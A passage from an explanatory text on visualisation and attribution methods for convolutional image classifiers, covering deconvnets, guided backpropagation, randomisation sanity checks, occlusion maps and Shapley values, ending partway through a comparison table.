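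Only the first of the three rules computes a derivative. The other two modify it, and there is no mathematical guarantee that the result still measures influence on the output. Researchers are still inventing backward rules. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), for example, derives new ones by treating attribution as a game between two players who choose paths through the network. It lists the misleading structure of modified gradients among the known problems of such methods, and argues that these problems matter more now that people use attributions to correct and steer models as well as to inspect them.

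### A network without pooling

Springenberg and colleagues needed a new rule because they had built a network with no pooling layers. It shrinks its feature maps by moving some filters more than one position at a time. The network has fewer than 10 million parameters, and its top prediction was wrong for 41.2% of ImageNet validation images, close to the 40.7% that Krizhevsky and colleagues had reported for a single network six times as large.

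A network without pooling has no switches, so its deconvnet uses no information from any particular photograph, and its pictures should show what a filter has learned in general. This worked for the first three layers, where each filter gave a clear pattern. For higher layers, the pictures had no sharp or recognisable structure.

Their explanation is that a unit in a low layer responds to more or less one pattern, which one picture can represent. A unit in a high layer responds to many different images, so no single picture can represent them all, and the projection has to start from a particular photograph. Guided backpropagation reintroduces information about the photograph through the ReLUs, using the record of which units were active in place of the switches.

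To compare the methods on equal terms, the researchers replaced the strides in the trained network with 2 by 2 max pooling so that switches were available. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, but they wrote that the deconvnet "fails completely" without switches. They acknowledged that adding the pooling after training may have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on a network trained with max pooling. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures. They judged the results by eye and showed four photographs for each comparison.

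Nie and colleagues give a mathematical reason why the deconvnet depends so heavily on switches. Pooling comes after the ReLU, so the values in a region are zero or positive, and the maximum usually belongs to an active unit. Unpooling sends the signal only to the maximum, which mostly keeps it away from inactive units, as the factor 1[x > 0] does in guided backpropagation. Without pooling, the deconvnet sends signals through units that were inactive in the forward pass, like unit 2 in the table. Unpooling is an imperfect substitute for that factor because a region can contain several active units and only one of them gets the signal. Nie and colleagues suspect that this causes the texture-like patterns often visible in deconvnet pictures.

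Sharpness, however, depends more on how the backward pass treats ReLUs than on the switches. Mahendran and Vedaldi tried eight versions of the backward pass, combining four ReLU rules with two kinds of unpooling, one using the switches and the other always putting the value in the centre of the region. The object's edges appeared only when the backward pass deleted negative signals. With guided backpropagation's rule, the object was still recognisable without switches, and arguably crisper than in the deconvnet picture that used them.

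*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, says guided backpropagation gives sharper and more interpretable visualisations. Sharpness makes a picture more plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, but in the toy network above, the rule that produces the sharpness also highlights a pixel with no influence.

### Nine pictures for each feature map

Each deconvnet picture covers only one activation in one photograph. To find out what a feature map responds to in general, Zeiler and Fergus searched the ImageNet validation set for the map's nine strongest activations. They projected each one back separately and showed the nine pictures in a grid beside a matching grid of the image patches they came from. Similarities among the pictures suggest what pattern the map detects, and differences suggest which variations of that pattern still activate it strongly. Activation maximisation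 had left open the question of these invariances.

They displayed a random selection of maps from layers 2 to 5 and described a progression:

| Layer | What the maps respond to | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Corners, and combinations of edges and colours | – |
| 3 | Textures | Mesh patterns, text |
| 4 | Parts typical of a class | Dogs' faces, birds' legs |
| 5 | Whole objects in varying poses | Keyboards, dogs |

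A measurement that doesn't use the deconvnet also supports the claim that higher layers tolerate more variation. Zeiler and Fergus shifted, scaled and rotated five images and measured how much the features changed. Small changes to the images had a large effect on layer 1 and a much smaller one on layer 7. The network's output was stable when they shifted or scaled the images, but generally not when they rotated them.

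One layer 5 map shows what the projections can add to the patches. Its nine patches seem to have little in common because their foreground objects are all different. The projections leave those objects out and show the grass behind them. Someone with only the patches would have to guess what the map responds to, as Erhan and colleagues had described.

As evidence that the reading is correct, Zeiler and Fergus point to their three occlusion photographs, where activity in the strongest layer 5 map dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in the map's picture. They took this as validation of the other pictures too. It does show that the pictures for those three maps were in the right place, but covering a region can't show whether the map needs the particular edges and textures in the picture. The grass map wasn't among the three, though it would have been easy to test by covering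 the grass in its nine images.

Some of what the pictures show comes from the search for photographs that strongly excite a unit. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that such a photograph already represents the unit before any projection. If all nine patches show dogs' faces, we would expect the nine projections to show them too. The nine strongest responses among 50,000 images also may not represent the moderate responses that make up most of a map's activity. Mahendran and Vedaldi's own deconvnet pictures were less sharp than the published ones. They thought Zeiler and Fergus's customised network might be the reason, but couldn't get a copy to check.

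Zeiler and Fergus also used the deconvnet to follow features during training, over 64 passes through the data. The pictures for the lower layers settled within a few passes, while those for the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50 passes. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that a network needs to train until it fully converges. Sudden jumps in these sequences need careful interpretation, because they occur when a different photograph produces the strongest activation.

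### From a picture to a better network

The paper's most practical result is a design change. Zeiler and Fergus rebuilt the 2012 network of Krizhevsky and colleagues, matched its reported error to within 0.1 percentage points, and found two problems in its first two layers. The first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. The deconvnet pictures of the second layer showed aliasing, which they attributed to the first layer's stride of 4.

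Aliasing happens when a grid samples a pattern too coarsely and a false, broader pattern appears. For example, if stripes repeat every 5 pixels and a filter moves 4 pixels at a time, it samples them at positions 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. It doesn't return to the same point in the pattern until position 20, so the stripes appear to repeat every 20 pixels. Avoiding this requires more than two samples per repeat, so a stride of 4 aliases any pattern that repeats in fewer than 8 pixels. A stride of 2 lowers the limit to 4 pixels.

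Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2. In the new network, the first-layer filters were more distinct, fewer of them were "dead", and the aliasing in the second-layer pictures was gone. The error fell too. The table gives the results for single networks on the validation set, where top-1 error counts every image whose first answer is wrong:

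| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2012 network | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| New network | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| New network with more maps in layers 3 to 5 | 37.5% | 16.0% |

The drop in error from 40.5% to 38.4% means about 1,050 more correct first answers on 50,000 images. For comparison, the last row shows that making the middle layers larger reduced the error by a further 0.9 points.

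It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the pictures, because the new network differs from the old one in other ways too. It has a stride of 2 in the second layer, and it connects all the maps in layers 3 to 5, where the 2012 network left out many connections. *Return of the Devil in the Details* (Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues, 2014) explains that those connections were left out so that the network could train on two graphics cards. Zeiler and Fergus report no run that changes only the first layer, so the 2.1-point improvement can be attributed only to all the changes together.

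The deconvnet was also needed to find only one of the two problems, the aliasing in the second layer. The missing middle range of frequencies was already visible in the first-layer filters. Even in the second-layer pictures, some of the regular pattern may have come from the projection itself. When a filter 11 pixels wide moves 4 pixels at a time, every fourth pixel in a row falls under two filter positions and the rest fall under three. The transposed filter therefore adds up more values at some pixels than at others, which can produce a grid in the picture even if the features are not aliased. With a width of 7 and a stride of 2, the counts alternate between 4 and 3, which is less uneven.

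*OverFeat* (Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues, 2013) also moved to a stride of 2, but it didn't mention pictures and explained only that a larger stride is faster but hurts accuracy. Fergus co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent evidence, but it shows that the change also had an ordinary justification. The paper's faster model kept the 11 by 11 filters and the stride of 4, yet its top-5 error was 17.12%, compared with 18.2% for the single network of 2012, so other design changes could also lower the error.

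Chatfield and colleagues adopted the smaller filters for one of their networks because they had helped on ImageNet. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) used even smaller 3 by 3 filters with a stride of 1 throughout, on the grounds that 3 by 3 is the smallest size that can distinguish left from right and up from down.

One good case supports using the deconvnet as a debugging aid. The pictures pointed to a specific layer and suggested a fix, and the new network's lower error rate confirmed the improvement without relying on anyone's interpretation of a picture. Pictures don't need to be as accurate for debugging as for explaining a decision, because a wrong hint only wastes a training run. Each run took about 12 days, so a method that narrows down the candidate changes is worth having. But no control tested whether the pictures were needed to find the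 change. Such a control would have given someone the same number of training runs without the pictures and compared the resulting networks.

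## Do deconvnet pictures explain the unit or class they are drawn for?

A deconvnet picture can help improve a network without accurately describing the unit it is drawn for, but Zeiler and Fergus also claimed that the pictures are accurate. They wrote that a picture shows the input pattern that caused an activation, with each structure weighted by its contribution. They added that the pictures implicitly show which parts of the image distinguish one class from another, because the network was trained to tell classes apart. If these claims are true, the picture should change when the projection starts from a different unit or class.

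### What covering the region confirms

The evidence for these claims is the three occlusion photographs, in which covering the region shown in a deconvnet picture lowered the activity of its feature map.

A picture made with much less computation would pass the same test. Suppose we ran an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no neural network, over the part of the photograph that the strongest unit responds to. Covering that region would lower the unit's activity by exactly as much as before, so the test confirms only where in the photograph the unit responds.

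Even the location of the highlighted region depends heavily on the architecture. A unit in layer 5 is connected to only part of the image, its receptive field, so its projection cannot show anything outside that part. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this limit accounts for most of the localisation in such pictures. The pictures fade towards the edges of the receptive field, and they faded in much the same way when the researchers replaced the weights of the backward pass with random ones.

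To test the drawn structure itself, someone would have to change it and leave the rest of the region in view. For example, they could smooth away the edges that the picture emphasises and check whether the activation falls further than it does after an equally large change to other details in the same place.

### Changing the unit and keeping the photograph

Mahendran and Vedaldi describe the picture as a function of the unit where the projection starts and the information saved from the forward pass. The deconvnet saves only the switches, while gradient saliency and guided backpropagation also save which ReLUs were active. Both the starting unit and the saved information can reflect what the unit responds to, since the photograph was chosen because it excited that unit strongly. To separate their effects, the researchers held the saved information fixed and changed only the starting unit.

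They ran a photograph of a house through the 2012 network of Krizhevsky and colleagues and projected back from the last pooling layer and from the class scores. For each layer, they started from the most active unit, another unit picked at random, and a random positive mixture of all the units. The pictures barely differed, particularly those from the class scores. They concluded that the saved information dominates the result and that such pictures are poor direct descriptions of individual units, especially deep ones.

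Their results with eight variants of the backward pass support the same conclusion. Deleting negative signals, using the record of active ReLUs and using the switches all made the pictures sharper, and none of the three depends on which unit is visualised.

To measure how much the switches reveal about a photograph, the researchers trained networks to reconstruct it from the classifier's output together with different parts of the saved information. The reconstruction error was 36% lower with only the switches than with only the record of active ReLUs, and 46% lower with both. The switches contain positions but no strengths, and positions are enough to recover outlines. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare this to a property of waves. Any photograph can be written as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase (the position of its crests). If we scramble the strengths but keep the phases, the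 outlines of the objects are still recognisable.

They also measured whether the maps pick out objects, using 4,276 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn outlines. For each photograph, they projected back from the highest class score, took the largest absolute colour value at every pixel, and gave the map to GrabCut, a program that turns a rough map into a precise outline. They scored the outlines by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the computed and true outlines divided by the area the two cover together. VGG-16 is a 16-layer network from 2014.

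| Map given to GrabCut | 2012 network | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 57.07 | 56.33 |
| Guided backpropagation | 55.57 | 56.25 |
| Deconvnet | 48.26 | 48.16 |
| Fixed blob in the centre | 46.27 | 46.27 |

The blob is the same for every photograph and involves no network, yet the deconvnet beat it by only two points. For the 2012 network, the deconvnet labelled a smaller share of pixels correctly than the blob did, 75.9% against 79.0%. Finding objects is only an indirect test of faithfulness, but networks like these mostly rely on the object, so a picture drawn for the class "dog" should favour the dog more than a blob in the middle does.

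Gradient saliency found the objects, but changing the starting class had little effect on it either. It emphasised whatever foreground object the network had detected, so its good score doesn't mean it explains a particular class.

### Why random weights give the photograph back

Nie and colleagues worked out why the starting point matters so little. They began with a network that has learned nothing. It has one convolutional layer with N filters, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that produces the logits, and every weight is drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero. Write y_j for the j-th patch of the image, w_i for the i-th filter, and V_ijk for the weight that connects filter i at patch j to class k. The logit of class k is then

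f_k = Σ V_ijk × relu(w_i · y_j), over all filters i and patches j

Guided backpropagation sends the following back to patch j:

Σ max(V_ijk, 0) × 1[w_i · y_j > 0] × w_i, over all filters i

The class k appears only in the first factor. That factor's values are random and unrelated to the filters, so with many filters they average out to the same positive constant for every class. The second factor keeps only the active filters, which are those that point to the same side as the patch. These filters are otherwise random, so when they are summed, their components perpendicular to the patch cancel and the sum points in the direction of the patch.

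We can see this with patches of two pixels and eight filters of length 1, spaced 45 degrees apart. For the patch (2, 1), four filters are active: (0.71, −0.71), (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). They add up to (2.41, 1), which is nearly proportional to the patch. With more filters, the match gets better. Adding up the active filters for every patch and putting each sum where its patch was gives back approximately the whole photograph, whichever class the picture is drawn for.

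The gradient doesn't do this, because it keeps the negative values of V. Positive and negative terms then cancel on average and leave noise. Without pooling, the deconvnet also gives noise, but because it lacks the second factor and so adds up filters that point in all directions. In the example, the eight filters sum to (0, 0). Max pooling mostly restores the missing factor, since the switches usually lead to active units. The deconvnet then recovers the photograph almost as guided backpropagation does.

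The experiments matched this. With 256 random filters and a photograph of a tabby cat, only guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat. With a max-pooling layer added, the deconvnet produced one too. In a VGG-16 with random weights, both methods reproduced the photograph in fine detail, while the gradient gave noise. A network with random weights has learned nothing about cats, so a clear picture of a cat from either method is not evidence that a network has learned to detect cats.

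The effect depends on small filters. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels with three colours has only 27 weights, and Nie and colleagues calculate that about a thousand such filters can recover the patches to within an error of 0.1. A hidden unit connected to every pixel has far more weights to average over. In their tests, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave worse pictures than a convolutional one with 64 filters.

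### Trained networks and other classes

The theory is looser for trained weights, which aren't random. Trained first-layer filters mostly respond to edges, so flat patches activate few of them and disappear from the picture. Later layers remove more of it. According to Nie and colleagues, every unit in the first fully connected layer then projects back to roughly the same filtered photograph, because the weights of different units have similar distributions. Their evidence for this step is the histograms of two randomly chosen units. But two units can have identical histograms and completely different weights, for example if one unit's weights are a shuffled copy of the other's. The step also requires the weights to be largely unrelated to the features below them, and training could easily change that. So for trained networks the measurements matter more than the derivation.

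For 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the researchers picked two class logits at random, drew a map for each and measured the distance between the maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. In the trained VGG-16, the deconvnet maps differed slightly more between classes than the guided ones, so the class has a small effect on them. Maps that hardly change with the class are called class-insensitive.

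This result is evidence against the deconvnet but only weak evidence for the gradient. Gradient maps also differed a lot between classes in the network with random weights, where the classes have no meaning. Noisy maps will differ a lot whether or not either one marks the right pixels. This may explain why Nie and colleagues found the gradient sensitive to the class, while Mahendran and Vedaldi, who judged by eye, saw the same foreground object emphasised each time.

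In another test, Nie and colleagues changed every pixel of a panda photograph by a tiny amount, chosen to make the trained network misclassify it. The network classified the altered photograph as "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed substantially, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures stayed almost the same. The deconvnet picture still showed the outline of a panda, so it did not explain why the network had classified the photograph as "busby".

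Training does affect the pictures, though. The researchers loaded trained weights into the lower layers of VGG-16, left the upper ones random and drew guided backpropagation pictures. The more convolutional layers were trained, the more of the background disappeared. Once the trained part reached the last group of convolutional layers, training the fully connected layers as well made almost no difference. The pictures therefore reflect how the convolutional layers filter a photograph and hardly at all how the final layers turn the remaining features into a class.

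Most of these tests start from class scores, whereas Zeiler and Fergus published pictures of feature maps in layers 2 to 5. The case against those pictures is weaker, especially for the lower layers. Springenberg and colleagues got clear patterns from their lowest layers without switches, and those patterns can only have come from the filters. Mahendran and Vedaldi also found that the choice of starting unit affected the picture less in deeper layers.

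The layer 5 map that responds to grass is harder to explain by the switches alone. If the switches determined everything, its nine pictures should have shown the foreground objects, but they showed the grass. Either the choice of feature map had some influence, or the grass had more edges than the objects in front of it. Projecting back from a different layer 5 map, at the same position in the same nine photographs, would show which explanation is right.

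### A linear model that the deconvnet gets wrong

Even when a picture comes from the unit's own filter, the filter may not look like what it detects. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Learning how to explain neural networks* with a two-pixel model. The quantity we want to read, y, is present only in the first pixel, so the signal is (1, 0) × y. A disturbance ε, which they call the distractor and which might be the scene's overall brightness, affects both pixels equally and adds (1, 1) × ε.

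The best filter for reading off y is w = (1, −1), because subtracting the second pixel from the first removes the disturbance:

w · x = (y + ε) − ε = y

Suppose y = 0.5 and ε = 2. The input is then (2.5, 2), and the output is 0.5, correctly equal to y. The signal in the input is (0.5, 0). But the deconvnet multiplies the output by the filter and returns (0.5, −0.5), so it marks both pixels equally strongly, although the second contains no information about y.

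If the disturbance were (1, 2) × ε instead, the best filter would be (1, −0.5), and the picture would change even though the signal stayed the same. In general, the filter has to be at right angles to the disturbance, so its direction depends heavily on the disturbance it has to cancel.

The output does depend on the second pixel, so a method meant to show dependence would be right to mark it. But Zeiler and Fergus said that their pictures show the input pattern that caused the activation, and by that standard the deconvnet fails even on a network this simple. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient produce the same result here, because the methods differ in how they handle ReLUs and this model has none.

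Kindermans and colleagues also checked whether deep networks face this problem in practice. For each neuron in VGG-16, they compared the direction of its weights with a direction estimated from data, and found that the estimated direction captured more of the information about the neuron's output. This suggests that the filters in a trained network use much of their capacity to cancel disturbances. Their new method, PatternNet, sends signals back along the estimated directions. It gives the correct answer for the linear model, but later turned out to share a fault with the deconvnet.

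### Destroying the network and redrawing the map

That fault emerged from a test that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They drew a map for a trained network, replaced the weights in one or more of its layers with random values, and drew the map again. This erased what the network had learned in those layers, so a map that depended on it should have changed. In the cascading version they randomised the top layer first and worked down to the bottom one. In another they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

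They measured how similar the maps were using several scores, including the rank correlation between pixels and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. They tested the ImageNet network Inception v3 and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Gradient saliency passed, but guided backpropagation maps barely changed however much of the network was destroyed.

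A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels. These networks could memorise their training images, reaching over 95% accuracy on them, but couldn't learn what distinguishes a zero from other digits. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector produces strikingly similar pictures without using a network, and that a viewer can easily mistake such edges for the reasons behind a prediction.

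The deconvnet itself wasn't among the methods they tested, but Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) included it in *When Explanations Lie*. Their study tested eight methods that modify the backward pass, using 200 validation images and three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Every method except DeepLIFT gave maps that were practically independent of the later layers, including the deconvnet, guided backpropagation and a relative of PatternNet. With these methods, maps drawn for the correct class and for a random one had an SSIM very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the rest.

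They also corrected the earlier result of Adebayo and colleagues, whose code had a bug that made guided backpropagation maps stay identical even when the early layers were randomised. The maps do change in that case, which fits the finding that the pictures depend on the convolutional filters, but they fail to reflect the later layers.

To see where the information gets lost, Sixt and colleagues replaced the backward signal with two different random signals, sent down from the same layer, and measured the angle between them at each layer below. With the failing methods, the two signals became almost parallel, with a cosine of at least 0.99 in nearly every case, so what arrived near the pixels hardly depended on what had been sent from above.

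Sixt and colleagues proved why this happens for some of the methods, which multiply the signal by a non-negative matrix at each layer. A long product of such matrices turns every input into nearly the same pattern. The proof doesn't extend to the deconvnet, because its filters contain negative weights and it rectifies the signal between layers, so its backward pass isn't a plain product of matrices. For the deconvnet, they rely on the theory of Nie and colleagues. They suggest that nobody noticed the problem sooner because most ImageNet photographs contain only one class of object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object.

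### What a failed randomisation test proves

Some researchers think this kind of test gets too much weight. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that random noise scores best on it. SSIM contains a term for how strongly two maps vary together, and this term is about zero for two unrelated maps of random noise. A program that ignored the network and drew new random noise each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradient maps resemble noise, so they may do well on the test partly for that reason rather than because they are faithful.

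The second objection is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of the network unchanged. Write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact lower part and g the randomised upper part. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on that pixel for any choice of g, so a faithful map has to leave it blank both before and after randomisation. In the researchers' photographs, the surface of a lake and a stretch of grass stayed irrelevant for this reason. In networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past it, randomising one layer may not change the output much. In ResNet-34, which has such connections, the logits before and after randomisation were clearly correlated. Guided backpropagation does badly on the randomisation test, but it did better than the gradient when the researchers covered the highest-scoring regions and measured the drop in the output.

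Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. If each image contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both give maps of that object because there is nothing else to highlight. They built images with several objects and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed, so this test gives no reason to prefer either.

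That result shows that guided backpropagation does more than copy the image. But it comes from comparing networks trained for different purposes, whose convolutional filters would differ. It doesn't show that the maps for two classes differ within a single network, which is what matters when someone asks why the network chose one class over another.

The objections of Binder and colleagues also leave the main findings about the deconvnet standing. Intact lower layers can explain why a map survives when only the top layers are random, but not why the deconvnet draws a detailed cat when every weight in VGG-16 is random. The objections also don't apply to comparisons between classes, where the network is unchanged and its output differs for each class. A failed randomisation test is therefore a reason to look closer, and in the deconvnet's case other evidence confirmed the problem. A pass proves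 less than people often assume, because random noise would also have low similarity. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which presents an image classifier designed to be interpretable, still uses the test in its original form and concludes from low similarity that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

### Input information instead of scores

In a more recent defence, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) accept most of these findings but reinterpret the maps. They argue that maps from modified backward passes show the input information that the network uses in its decision, rather than a score for each pixel. On this view, the maps should be expected to resemble the photograph.

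Their argument starts from the same picture of filters on the patch's side, but it needs weaker assumptions than Nie and colleagues' argument. The random weights don't have to follow a bell curve, as long as they favour no direction. A second theorem explains how the effect carries through several layers. When the signal at one layer resembles that layer's activations, the signal at the layer below will resemble its own activations more closely. Randomising the weights doesn't stop this, but deleting most of them does. When the researchers deleted most of the weights in VGG-16, the maps lost much of their content.

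These theorems apply to what Zheng and colleagues call negative filtering rules, which start with the ordinary gradient and remove some of its terms in a way that makes the result more similar to the layer's activations. Guided backpropagation is such a rule because it blocks signals at inactive units, as the gradient does, and also removes negative signals. The deconvnet doesn't fit the definition because it lets signals through inactive units, which adds terms that the gradient blocks. Zheng and colleagues prove nothing about it and don't include it in their experiments. Max pooling makes the deconvnet behave much like guided backpropagation, so their conclusion may hold approximately, but nobody has shown how good the approximation is.

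For guided backpropagation, the researchers tested their reading by feeding the maps back as input images to a ResNet18 that classified 92.47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They measured how well the maps preserved the evidence for the network's decision. For one group of images, the map alone was enough to reproduce the decision, while for the rest the decision changed considerably. The network was right more often in the first group. This is evidence that the maps retain something the network needs, since if they were meaningless, whether a map reproduced the decision shouldn't predict whether that decision was correct.

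Still, the theorems don't fully establish that the maps show "information used in the decision". Experiments by Zheng and colleagues confirm that the theorems hold best for random weights, since the maps resembled the input more in a random VGG-16 than in a trained one. A random network makes no meaningful decision, so resemblance to the input can't by itself show that the network used what the map displays. A safer reading is that the map shows which details of the photograph kept units active during the forward pass. Their own examples fit this reading. When a network mistook a magnifying glass for a bathtub, maps drawn from successive layers showed colour and background fading while a drain became more prominent. That suggests where the mistake began, and a researcher could test it by covering the drain and checking whether the network still ranks "tub" first.

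## When does covering one region give the wrong importance?

An occlusion map could mislead even if part of a photograph could be removed without leaving a grey square or any other trace. The map records only what happens when one region is missing and everything else is visible. It misrepresents a region's importance if the network can use other parts of the image instead, or if the region matters only in combination with another.

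Let u(S) be the network's output when only the regions in the set S are visible. The occlusion score of region i is then u(all regions) − u(all regions except i). Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, point out that an image with d regions has 2^d possible sets of visible regions. Occlusion tests only the full set and the d sets that leave out one region.

### Redundant and joint evidence

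Suppose a network computes f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are each 1 if their region is visible and 0 if it is covered. With both regions visible, f is 1, and it stays at 1 when either one is covered. Both regions therefore get an importance score of 0, although covering both would lower f to 0. The photograph of two golden retrievers in the study by Bazzani and colleagues looks like a real case of this, since the second dog kept the network's score high when the first was hidden.

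*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the same function to show that backward passes fail here too. The function needs only one ReLU, with h = relu(1 − x₁ − x₂) and f = 1 − h. At (1, 1) the ReLU's input is −1, so the unit is inactive and the gradient is 0 for both regions. The deconvnet lets signals through inactive units, but it sets negative signals to zero. The signal reaching this unit is −1, so the deconvnet's picture is also blank.

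The opposite problem arises with f = x₁ × x₂, for example in a network that recognises a bicycle only if both wheels are visible. Covering either region lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each region gets a score of 1, and the scores add up to 2 even though the output is only 1. Each score correctly gives the effect of covering its region, but the scores aren't shares of the output.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation among players in a game, handles both cases. Start with everything covered and uncover the regions one at a time. Record how much the output changes when region i appears, repeat this for every possible order, and take the average:

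φ_i = average over all orders of [u(regions before i, and i) − u(regions before i)]

Two regions can be uncovered in only two orders. In the redundant case, whichever region comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. In the joint case, the first region adds nothing and the second adds 1. Averaged over the two orders, each region scores one half in both cases, and the scores add up to the output. Occlusion amounts to using only the orders in which region i comes last.

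Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete of these summaries. It always divides up the full difference in output between the intact and the empty image, gives equal values to regions with equal effects, and gives zero to a region that never changes the output. But it can assign one half to each of two regions both in a network that still recognises the object with one of them hidden and in a network that doesn't. The occlusion score is more informative about whether a classifier will cope with a hidden wheel.

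Showing each region alone, as well as covering it, can distinguish redundant regions from jointly needed ones. Alone, a redundant region raises the output by 1 and a jointly needed region raises it by 0, the reverse of their occlusion scores. This only doubles the number of forward passes. With a real network, however, the output may mean little, because a photograph with a single visible region is very unlike the training images.

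### Saturated probabilities

As an earlier example showed, a probability near 1 barely moves even when the logit drops a lot. The softmax can therefore make evidence look redundant even when the rest of the network simply adds it up. Take two classes and two regions, each of which adds 5 to the margin, the logit of the chosen class minus the logit of its rival:

| Visible regions | Margin | Probability |
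|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 0.99995 |
| One | 5 | 0.9933 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 |

Covering one region halves the margin from 10 to 5 but lowers the probability by only 0.007. Covering the other region as well lowers the probability by a further 0.49, about 74 times as much. Occlusion covers each region separately, so each scores 0.007 on a map of probability drops and 5 on a map of margin drops.

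Shrikumar and colleagues met the same problem with their attribution method, DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, such as an all-black image, and divides the difference in output among the inputs. In their example, the network adds two inputs and converts the sum to a probability, and the reference for both inputs is 0. Inputs of 50 and 0 get contributions of 0.5 and 0. Inputs of 100 and 100 get only 0.25 each, because the probability can't rise any further and the same increase is split between them. An input of 100 therefore gets half as much credit as an input of 50. To avoid this, they compute contributions to the logit instead of the probability.

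A single logit leaves out the rival classes, though. A region that raises every logit by 2 gets a score of 2, even though it doesn't change the probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest subtracting the region's average contribution across all classes, which brings this score to 0. Another option is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). With two classes it equals the margin between the two logits, and with more it compares the chosen class with all the others combined. Researchers can calculate it from the probabilities alone, provided they aren't rounded too much.

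Whether to map the probability, the margin or the log-odds depends on what the map is for. The probability shows how close the network is to changing its answer, while the other two are better for finding the evidence behind that answer. When the network is nearly certain how to classify a photograph, a probability map like Zeiler and Fergus's can make a region look unimportant even though it supplies half of the evidence.

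Switching from probabilities to logits doesn't help with redundancy inside the network. A function like min(1, x₁ + x₂) can arise in any layer, and the logit is then just as flat as the probability.

### Small and large occluders

Redundancy also explains why small occluders often have little effect on the output. Suppose a texture fills ten cells of an image and any four of them are enough for the network's full output, so that the output is f = min(1, n/4), where n is the number of visible cells. Hiding up to six cells has no effect, hiding eight halves the output, and hiding all ten reduces it to zero. A small occluding square therefore produces a blank map, even though the output depends entirely on the texture.

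Covering a larger square reveals such evidence but measures only the combined effect of everything under it. This spreads credit to neighbouring pixels, as in the earlier strip of four cells, and can make opposite effects cancel out. If one cell raises the logit by 3 and its neighbour lowers it by 3, covering both leaves the logit unchanged.

The stride determines which pixels the occluder covers together. Moving a 32-pixel square 32 pixels at a time divides a 224-pixel image into 49 blocks. An object 30 pixels wide will usually lie across several blocks, so no position hides all of it, and the part left visible may be enough for the network to recognise it. With a stride of 8, one position will hide nearly the whole object.

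*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* tests how well occluding single pixels predicts the effect of removing many at once. The researchers scored each pixel by replacing it alone with zero. They removed random sets of n pixels and compared the change in the output with the sum of those pixels' scores, using 100 sets for each n and about 1,000 inputs per dataset. The two agree by definition when n = 1, but their correlation fell steadily as n grew to about 80% of the input. It stayed high for nearly every n only in a shallow text classifier that behaved almost like a linear model.

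"Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks" compares five attribution methods, including one-pixel occlusion. It proves that none of them can predict the effect of removing pixel sets of every size unless the model behaves linearly, because a single number per pixel can't describe how pixels interact.

In their test on a handwritten zero, they removed pixels in the order of importance given by one-pixel occlusion, then repeated the test with the order given by integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient while the image fades in from black. For the first 20 pixels or so, the occlusion order lowered the output faster. After that, the integrated gradients order had the larger effect. One-pixel occlusion had found the pixels that matter most individually but missed groups that matter together.

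No occluder size is right for every image, but comparing two sizes can help show how regions interact. If the regions' effects add up, the drop from covering a 64-pixel square equals the sum of the drops from covering its four 32-pixel quarters. A larger drop suggests that the quarters can substitute for each other, as in the redundant example, where the sum is 0 and the joint drop is 1. A smaller drop suggests that the network needs the quarters together. If both kinds of interaction are present, they may partly cancel out.

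### Three choices behind every removal method

Covert and colleagues found 26 explanation methods that work by removing parts of the input, and describe each of them by three choices:

- how to remove the parts, for example by painting them grey or blurring them;
- which behaviour of the model to watch, such as a probability or the error on a labelled example;
- how to summarise the results for many sets of parts in one explanation.

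Saturated probabilities come from the choice of behaviour, and errors with redundant or joint evidence come from the summary. Because the choices are independent, a researcher can keep the grey square and change only the summary. The table compares four summaries on the two examples, with a third region added that the network ignores. The last row anticipates a method that averages the output over random masks:

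| Summary | Each redundant region | Each jointly needed region | Ignored region |
|---|---|---|---|
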